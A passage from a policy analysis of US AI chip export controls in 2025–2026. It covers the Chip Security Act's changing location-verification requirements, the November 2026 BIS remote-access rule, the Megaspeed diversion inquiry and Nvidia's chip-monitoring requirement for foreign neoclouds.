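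Commerce and the Defense Department would then have had a year to study further mechanisms, which had to include workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing) and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce would have had to require any further mechanism it judged appropriate within two years of finishing the study.

### How the requirement changed

Huizenga's side began to loosen the text within ten weeks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, doubled the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". By late August, when Huizenga filed the measure as an amendment, it required only a mechanism that "permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025).

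Huizenga filed the most recent full House version on June 28, 2026, as a proposed amendment to the new defense bill. The 24-page *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) differs from Cotton's bill in almost every important provision.

| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably show whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
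| Products covered | Chips and computers under the listed codes | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required from authorized exporters | Commerce may require them |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Available after 30 days' notice to Congress |

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names. The mechanism might therefore meet the new standard without detecting a chip's move from an approved data center in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Indonesia.

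The standard also fits the H200 poorly, because Chinese customers can already have licensed chips in a destination of concern. A location signal from Shanghai would not show whether an approved internet company or a military laboratory had the chip. Commerce would probably need audits to find out, and Beijing might not allow them.

The reporting provision became weaker because Commerce could leave it out, but its terms were potentially stronger. If Commerce included it, companies might have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to fix any fault. Cotton's version would have required them to report only once they had credible information that something was wrong.

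Industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, probably explains the longer deadlines, as Rehman assumes. The June version also includes the technical review that trade groups had asked for, although the review would start only after the bill became law.

### Can Commerce comply without changing the chip?

Like the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, the June version would let Commerce rely entirely on inspections and records. It lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

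- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for all of its chips
- delay-based location checks using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the March version, under which the mechanisms could include "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers".

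The company statement option would suit large American cloud providers. Microsoft, for example, could attest to the chips in its own foreign data centers if Commerce accepted that Microsoft kept continuous and secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could also accept statements from other companies it considers reliable, but the text specifies the control test only for American companies and their subsidiaries. A foreign company could face an easier test unless Commerce wrote a similar one into its regulation.

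This could matter in the UAE. The bill would cover G42's new chips even though the company is exempt from licensing. But if Commerce judged G42 reliable, the company might satisfy the law by vouching for its own chips.

Rehman's main criticism is that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. This is a real weakness given the replica servers in the Super Micro case, but Commerce could correct it by regulation because the definition doesn't rule out surprise visits.

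The June version also contains a rule of construction, a clause that rules out certain readings of the law. Under this clause, the bill does not direct Commerce to require either a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware or anything that might hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places).

These clauses do not prohibit Commerce from requiring new hardware. Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered such a requirement, but it might still impose one under its existing export control powers, which the bill expressly preserves. A foreign buyer who worries that location checks will lead to remote shutdowns would therefore get some reassurance, but no guarantee.

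So the bill has gone from requiring a location capability in every covered export to letting Commerce decide whether to require one.

### How much would Commerce decide?

Commerce would have a sequence of deadlines. The dates below assume that Trump signed the bill in late December 2026.

| Step | Time after the bill becomes law | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
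| Proposed regulation | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final regulation | One year | December 2027 |
| First study of improved mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Latest date to require improvements from that study | Up to four years | December 2030 |

The first report, which Commerce itself would write, would largely determine the strength of the law. In the March version, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version replaced that phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the report. If Commerce recommended audits in high-risk countries and company statements elsewhere, its regulation would not have to go further.

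The recommended mechanisms would have to be effective at detecting diversion and smuggling, technically feasible, and cost-effective. Commerce would also have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which would give the Defense Department a formal role but not a veto. The Defense Department has no formal role in approving new buyers under the UAE rule.

The phrase "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" is another limit, which protects chipmakers from having to invent something within a year. But Nvidia now runs software that estimates which country a chip is in, so Commerce would find it harder to call such checks infeasible if the bill became law in December 2026 than if Congress had passed it in 2025.

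To waive any of the requirements, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that a sufficient volume of foreign chips fell outside the requirement and that its existing powers had not dealt with them. That would be hard to show while Huawei had few chips to export. Congress would receive a quantitative justification 30 days in advance, but the bill gives it no special power to block the waiver.

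It could also be difficult to sue Commerce for missing a deadline or writing a weak rule, because the bill carries over the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the usual procedures for challenging agency decisions. The bill also carries over the act's confidentiality provision, which would protect location records from thieves but make it harder for outsiders to judge the program.

Commerce would gain the power, though not the obligation, to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. This power might matter more than any single mechanism. Under Cotton's version, only authorized exporters had to supply information for the record. The June version extends that duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips, which could help investigators follow a shipment through several resellers.

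The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 through 2031. Congress would have to appropriate that money separately. Ten people could write regulations and pursue unlicensed exporters, but they could not realistically inspect data centers worldwide, so the estimate makes sense only if companies do most of the checks. The total is slightly less than the highest estimate for running a network of landmark servers for a single year.

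### The House committee vote and the arguments

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro smuggling indictment gave the legislation new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives a count of 42-0. Either way, the bill had broad support from both parties.

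Rep. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). This reasoning fits the administration's wish to sell more chips abroad. Cotton had made the connection in his bill, stating that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June version would direct Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with approved mechanisms.

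Huizenga presented the bill as support for the AI Action Plan's recommendation, which made it harder for the administration to object to the basic idea. Hawkish groups outside Congress also backed the bill. FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged committee members in its *Action Alert* (2026) to vote for it as a bipartisan measure against smuggling.

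Opponents argued that attackers could exploit the verification mechanism itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out that chipmakers sell the same products in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in American military or government systems. The center also feared that attackers could disable chips, and it cited the provision in Cotton's bill on changing how illegally acquired chips function.

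The June version addresses part of this objection. It leaves out the study of ways to change illegally acquired chips, does not apply to chips in the United States, and directs Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it considers improved mechanisms. A flaw could still affect American users if Nvidia put the same firmware in every chip, but Nvidia could offer the location check as separate software that domestic customers don't install.

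The full House did not vote separately on the measure after the committee approved it. In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment to add it to the House defense bill, but the House does not appear to have voted on that amendment. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a different Huizenga amendment, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain.

On June 30 the House rejected the rule for debating the defense bill, 198-224, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The rule would have allowed 312 amendments and attached an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. The House passed the bill on July 22 by 219-206, largely along party lines, as MeriTalk reported. The Chip Security Act had far more bipartisan support in committee than the defense bill had on the floor.

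### The two companion bills

In the Senate, supporters promoted the Chip Security Act alongside two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act covers which chips American companies may sell to China and other countries of concern, and the MATCH Act covers the equipment China needs to make its own chips.

Mast's version of the AI Overwatch Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. Democrats supported it after it gained a two-year ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other adversaries, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, had proposed a ban that would also have covered the H200. The compromise stopped sales of Blackwell chips but did not ban those of the H200 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

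For other advanced chips that need a license, the bill would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed approval, a process modeled on the review of foreign arms sales. To stop a license, both chambers would have to pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. Trump vetoed such resolutions in 2019, when Congress tried to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The review would give lawmakers information and a chance to object in public, but the Blackwell ban would constrain the president much more.

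By July, Senate negotiators had shortened the ban to 18 months. If it took effect in late December 2026 and wasn't extended, it would expire around June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. A two-year ban would have left less than a month. The shorter ban could therefore give Trump another chance to bargain over Blackwell chips, although they would be an older generation by then.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Chairman Mast argued that China couldn't make its own advanced chips without such machines and parts. The bill matters especially to the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

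The bills partly depend on one another. A ban on Blackwell sales would raise the price smugglers could charge in China, which would make location checks more useful. If China could make enough good chips of its own, neither the ban nor the checks would achieve much.

### Into the Senate's defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its defense bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4784* (2026), to the full Senate in June. The three chip measures entered through a proposed manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for floor debate. A news article reproduced in Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported on July 15 that the package would include all three. Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, had pushed for them with Elizabeth Warren.

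WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) carried the senator's announcement the same day. "Secures" overstated the progress, because the chip measures had support from senior senators but the full Senate had not voted on them. The day before the announcement, Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. When Cooper and Burke compared the defense bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), they still had to use the committee's text for the Senate side.

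Beijing almost immediately denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the United States, much of the tech industry opposed all three bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged lawmakers in November to pass a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

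A reasonable procedural argument for leaving the chip measures out is that they would affect a huge industry and neither chamber had debated them separately on the floor. But passing them separately would take scarce floor time, and House committee members had already voted on all three. Congress also routinely uses the defense bill to pass other legislation. The House version, for example, would renew the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial production for national defense, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

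### The position in early December 2026

Sen. Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. He chairs the Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate and received Cotton's bill in 2025. On December 3, the day Jensen Huang testified before his committee, Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and Bloomberg reported that the text could come out within days, as Faisal recounts.

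As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The location verification provision could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was at this stage of the previous year's defense bill. But the White House had openly opposed the GAIN AI Act, and it had not publicly taken a side on location verification.

The White House's silence is hard to interpret. In January, Mast said he had based his changes to the AI Overwatch Act partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, but agencies often help draft bills without endorsing them. Officials might want to avoid a public fight they could lose, or they might still be seeking changes in private. Trump could also veto the whole defense bill. He vetoed an earlier one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

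For location verification, the bill's final wording matters almost as much as whether it passes. Negotiators could keep the June version's link to Commerce's own recommendations, return to "the maximum extent practicable", or write something else. They could also narrow or remove the waiver. Those choices would determine whether Commerce had to seek the strongest practical checks or could settle for company statements and scheduled audits.

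## Why did the administration tighten its own rules in November 2026?

BIS exempted the main Emirati buyers from licensing in July but tightened its rules four months later. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales of advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. New evidence doesn't fully explain the timing, because the government had already been investigating suspected diversion for about two years. BIS acted during a scandal over one of Nvidia's customers, while Congress was deciding whether to put its own chip controls in the defense bill.

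### The evidence of diversion

Since Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The departments did not say how many of the 17 have been convicted. They also did not name the cases, but they presumably counted the Super Micro prosecution, whose three defendants allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors. If the allegation is true, the smugglers defeated one of the main checks that the government relies on after a chip ships.

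Procurement records, another kind of evidence, show that blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). Such records can prove that a prohibited buyer has a chip, but they usually don't show who brought it into China or where it left the legal supply chain.

Chinese developers can also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting time on them in another country. Sen. Tim Scott cited reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott called it unacceptable, but it was generally legal. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim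 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that it would have needed a license to buy.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company based in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

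Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months, and that there was "no evidence" of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". BIS has not published its results, so outsiders can't check either statement. But the Justice Department's investigation was still open in November 2026, which suggests the government did not consider the matter settled.

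The case is important because of the amount of money involved. Alice Huang reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If a fifth of them did, they would be worth as much as all the licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The government has not endorsed any figure. Its joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not give the number or value of the chips under investigation (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report).

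Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations related to server purchases. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses related to those declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore also barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people.

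The inquiry drew little public attention until reports emerged that Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) attributes the scrutiny to those reports. Some American officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese espionage, but no one has proved it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information, not a fully trained spy. In written Senate testimony, Jensen Huang said that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, that he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that the US government had never given him an intelligence briefing about her.

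### Did Commerce slow the investigation?

The New York Times reported on November 9 that Commerce had halted its Megaspeed investigation in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department. The paper said Commerce did so after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and told them that a senior Commerce official had agreed to the contact. Another Taiwanese report, 吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, identifies the lawyer as Tim Teter, dates the contact to August 2025, and says Teter mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Commerce officials say the senior official did not interfere or tell investigators to share information with Nvidia.

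The two departments issued their joint statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but the statement doesn't specify when the Justice Department took over. If it took over right after the June inspection, Teter's reported contact came later and can't have caused the transfer. If it took over in August or later, the newspaper's account remains possible.

Also in August 2025, Commerce issued Nvidia's H20 licenses and Trump announced the 15% revenue share. No public evidence connects those decisions with the Megaspeed case. But Commerce was negotiating with Nvidia over its sales while investigating one of the company's customers, an awkward position for an enforcement agency.

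The Financial Times also reported that Commerce had delayed adding Megaspeed to its Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to receive American technology. Megaspeed was still not on the list in mid-November 2026. A criminal case can justify waiting, because a public listing may alert suspects, but that reason is weak here because agents had openly inspected Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

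### Licenses for renting computing power to China

The first part of the November rule restricts remote access. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, in any country, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and it applies to indirect access, for example through a reseller.

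BIS put an end-use control on the chips rather than declaring cloud computing itself an export. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services without completely overturning it.

To convert the threshold into chips, one divides it by each chip's TPP:

| Chip | TPP | Number of chips at 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| B30A (Blackwell, proposed for China) | Above 28,800 | Fewer than 420 |
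| B200 (full-size Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 330 |

The B200 figure assumes 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. About 760 H100s would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers, a small part of a modern AI data center but enough for a company to do serious training. By comparison, several Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each under American licenses.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how long a customer uses them. A data center that rented 700 H100s to a Chinese company for a year would apparently stay below the limit, while one that rented 800 for a week would exceed it, despite supplying far less computing in total. A limit on total chip-hours would match the security concern better, but regulators would need usage records to enforce it.

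BIS anticipated some ways of avoiding the limit. An operator can't avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two sites, because the limit applies to "linked data centers" that share work and data as a single system. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the operator was not part of the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the limit, since BIS removed the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

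The rules include a large exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, and inspectors visiting the site would see the same servers in both cases. To enforce the exception, BIS would need reliable records of what the chips were computing, and operators have an incentive to describe their customers' work as recommendation.

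BIS will review license applications case by case and did not publish a presumption for or against approval. A Chinese company could still rent thousands of American chips abroad if BIS approved.

### Licenses for five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS said these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and had contact with Malaysian inspectors, and Scott named Thailand in connection with remote access. BIS gave no separate evidence for Indonesia or Brazil in its summary of the rule.

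The requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Microsoft, for example, can keep equipping its own data centers in Malaysia without a license. But an American company would still need a license under the first part of the rule if it rented too much of its data centers' capacity to Chinese customers.

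| Data center | Customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese AI company using 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese AI company using 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese AI company using 500 H100s | No |

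If this requirement had existed when Nvidia was supplying Megaspeed, BIS could have questioned the sales before the chips left the factory. It might still have approved them, because Megaspeed could have provided plausible paperwork. But BIS could have attached conditions and limited the quantity, instead of starting an investigation afterwards.

The exception for American companies is easier to defend than a blanket exemption because US authorities can directly reach those companies' executives and records. The exception also gives American companies a considerable advantage over local cloud companies, which must wait for licenses to buy the same chips. Critics objected that the AI Diffusion Rule treated friendly countries as second-tier, and these five countries could make the same complaint about the new rule.

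A third part of the rule applies to companies that make or package advanced chips, which must presume that certain designs are controlled AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in certain countries. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have tried to use a subsidiary in a third country to have a foreign factory make its AI chips.

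### When the requirements apply

The rule took effect when BIS published it on November 19, so new shipments needed licenses from that day. BIS gave exporters a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way.

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they could "face future export restrictions". They can keep serving those customers during the 90 days, but the extra time doesn't apply to new chip purchases.

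BIS's earlier position on cloud services helps explain the threat of future restrictions. If a data center bought its chips legally and renting them out was not an export, it is unclear what law the operator would break by continuing. BIS can still refuse to let it buy more chips, a serious threat to a cloud company that needs each new generation. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing data centers "contestable". The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

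### What safeguards does the rule contain?

The main safeguard is due diligence. Data centers, foreign factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in China or another embargoed country. BIS also gets reports on chips going to American companies in the five high-risk countries. BIS doesn't mention location verification, tamper evidence or any other chip feature in its summary of the rule.

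Due diligence works best when a customer's ownership is on record and the customer tells the truth. It can do little about the shell companies that smugglers typically use. The rule mostly adds earlier and more demanding paperwork, but the license requirement lets BIS impose stronger safeguards as conditions on sales in Singapore and Malaysia that previously needed no license.

The rule also lets the commerce secretary add any country to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Like the UAE rule, this provision doesn't mention the Defense Department. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the secretary also has wide discretion over which buyers warrant more safeguards.

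BIS also warned that it would consider three measures against governments that tolerate evasion: import restrictions on their goods, new chip license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in an export control rule. They would let the US government use trade to put pressure on a country such as Malaysia, which could seek relief by promising stricter enforcement or by offering something unrelated to chips. Even this published rule therefore leaves plenty of room for bargaining.

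### Who wrote the rule, and why then?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally presents its rules as its own. This time, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Treasury runs financial sanctions, but the law gives Commerce the power to write these export regulations.

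BIS did not explain the wording. Commerce may have been distancing itself from a policy it disliked. Or the White House may have wanted to show that officials outside Commerce had taken charge, while the press was questioning the department's conduct in the Megaspeed case. The second explanation fits reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick disagreed over chip exports, but it fits poorly with the rule itself, which increased Lutnick's powers.

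The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. BIS announced the rule on November 15, three days after Jensen Huang resigned and 17 days after the New York Times reported the suspicions about Alice Huang. Officials could hardly have written 132 pages of detailed regulation in that time, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited". They more likely had a draft already, and the publicity overcame whatever had been holding it back. Morrison Foerster also points to predictions of intense congressional oversight. By acting first, the administration could tell lawmakers that it had dealt with remote access without a statute.

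BIS issued the rule in November 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping. A year earlier, trade talks with China had led BIS to suspend a rule. Its decision to tighten controls this time, despite the approaching summit, suggests that the pressure to act was strong, although Trump could still use license approvals as a concession.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

Nvidia announced its own measures on November 30, three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify. It will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors chips and estimates where they are. The software is free, and Nvidia said the requirement would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company also said it would apply the new remote access rule to its servers worldwide.

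Nvidia is creating or expanding three senior posts, one for compliance, one for security, and one for global intelligence and national security (Morales 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). The compliance chief will report to both Huang, the chief executive, and the board, according to Stanciuc. Reporting to the board could matter if a future dispute involved Huang's own dealings with a customer.

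The new requirement is a seller's contract term, the second of five levels of commitment that a chip feature can have. Customers must accept it, though no law makes Nvidia impose it. Still, a foreign neocloud that refuses now risks losing access to the most sought-after chips on the market, and few government penalties would be as effective.

The program would have covered a customer like Megaspeed. If Megaspeed had installed the software and its chips had later gone to China, Nvidia might have seen them report from the wrong country or stop reporting. The program might not catch a distributor that diverted chips before a neocloud installed them. Nvidia's requirement also does not cover other foreign buyers, such as universities and ordinary companies with their own servers.

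Because the software doesn't identify who is renting a chip, Nvidia and its customers will need other records, such as contracts and payment details, to comply with the first part of the November rule.

Better monitoring could also create a legal risk for Nvidia. The new control requires exporters to get a license when they have "knowledge" of how a data center will use the chips. If the software showed that a customer's earlier chips had disappeared, Nvidia would find it much harder to claim ignorance when that customer ordered more. Nvidia therefore has a reason to act on the data it collects, but other companies might avoid collecting any to limit their own risk.

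### Diversion at the December 3 hearing

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's December 3 hearing. Scott opened by saying that national security had been and still was in jeopardy, and he demanded that Nvidia preserve all related documents. Sen. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify chip sales to China. She also questioned the administration's role, asking "why our government let him do that".

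In a carefully worded written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. This describes what Nvidia believed when it made each sale, so it could be true even if customers diverted a great many chips. Huang also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent media reports had raised more questions, and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

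He went further under questioning and reversed his 2025 position, telling senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. His admission removes the simplest argument against requiring location checks, which was that there was no smuggling to detect. It doesn't show how many chips are missing, or that Nvidia knew about particular shipments.

Huang also acknowledged that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Nvidia's directors had already voted unanimously on November 23 to reinstate him, saying that information from the US government had left them confident he posed no security risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. The administration had therefore helped decide who would run Nvidia while it was still investigating a former Nvidia customer.

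Lutnick may have to answer for the government's part before lawmakers, who have authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear on December 17. They could ask him when the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case, why the company is still not on the Entity List, and why two other parts of the government wrote his department's rule.

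## By what routes could deal-making block or help a chip mandate?

Analysts, officials and companies disagree about whether individual deals make a chip mandate less likely. Some argue that a government that asks for money stops asking for safeguards, or that constant negotiation wears out the agency that would have to write the mandate. Others reply that a deal can impose technical terms long before Congress acts. Most of these arguments imply predictions that can be checked against events since 2025.

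### Payment in place of safeguards

A buyer will give up only so much for access to chips, so a demand for money could crowd out a demand for monitoring. In March 2026, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, raised a similar concern about a draft rule that Alper and Nellis had reported on for Reuters. The rule could have required licenses for AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Khan said it could help against diversion, but feared that officials wanted it "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, likewise describes growing use of export controls as a foreign policy tool.

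The draft set different terms for different quantities of chips:

| Number of chips | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | No license needed if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

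If money displaces safeguards, the technical terms should weaken as orders grow, because the government can ask for more money. The draft partly fits this pattern. Only the smallest orders had a software requirement, and officials were considering investment as an alternative to security guarantees for the largest. But a ban on clusters makes sense only for small orders, because anyone who buys 200,000 chips wants a cluster. The H200 deal also combined a payment with a laboratory test, although Trump and Huang agreed on the price weeks before BIS published the test.

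The Commerce Department withdrew the draft eight days after the Reuters report. An administration official called the draft preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). It is unclear whether the technical terms, the investment terms or the worldwide scope caused the withdrawal.

### Do legal sales remove the reason to track chips?

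Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. "That context may not exist for much longer," he said. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, saw White House policy shifting toward protecting American companies' market share. Legal sales could also reduce demand for smuggled chips, which would leave less smuggling to detect.

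So far, legal sales have been too small to test this argument properly. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. That is at least twice the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026. Miller also pointed out that Blackwell chips were still banned and far better than anything China could make, so smugglers would still have a market.

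Officials also remain concerned about smuggling. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS and defended the H200 sales, has called chip smuggling to China "just a fact" and worried that the cases his agency catches are "just the tip of the iceberg". Winter-Levy's argument would be stronger if Washington allowed Blackwell sales and Beijing let its companies buy freely.

### Short-lived terms and long design cycles

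Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress argues that BIS should announce which security features would earn a chip easier access to foreign markets, then let companies compete to build them. He proposed this in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, while the AI Diffusion Rule was still on the books. The plan would work only if chipmakers expected the reward to still exist when their product was ready, and recent policy gives them little reason to expect that.

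| Term | Time until the government reversed or dropped it |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 4 months from publication |
| Effective ban on H20 sales | 3 months |
| Restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies | 6 weeks |
| License conditions on new chips for G42 | Under 8 months |

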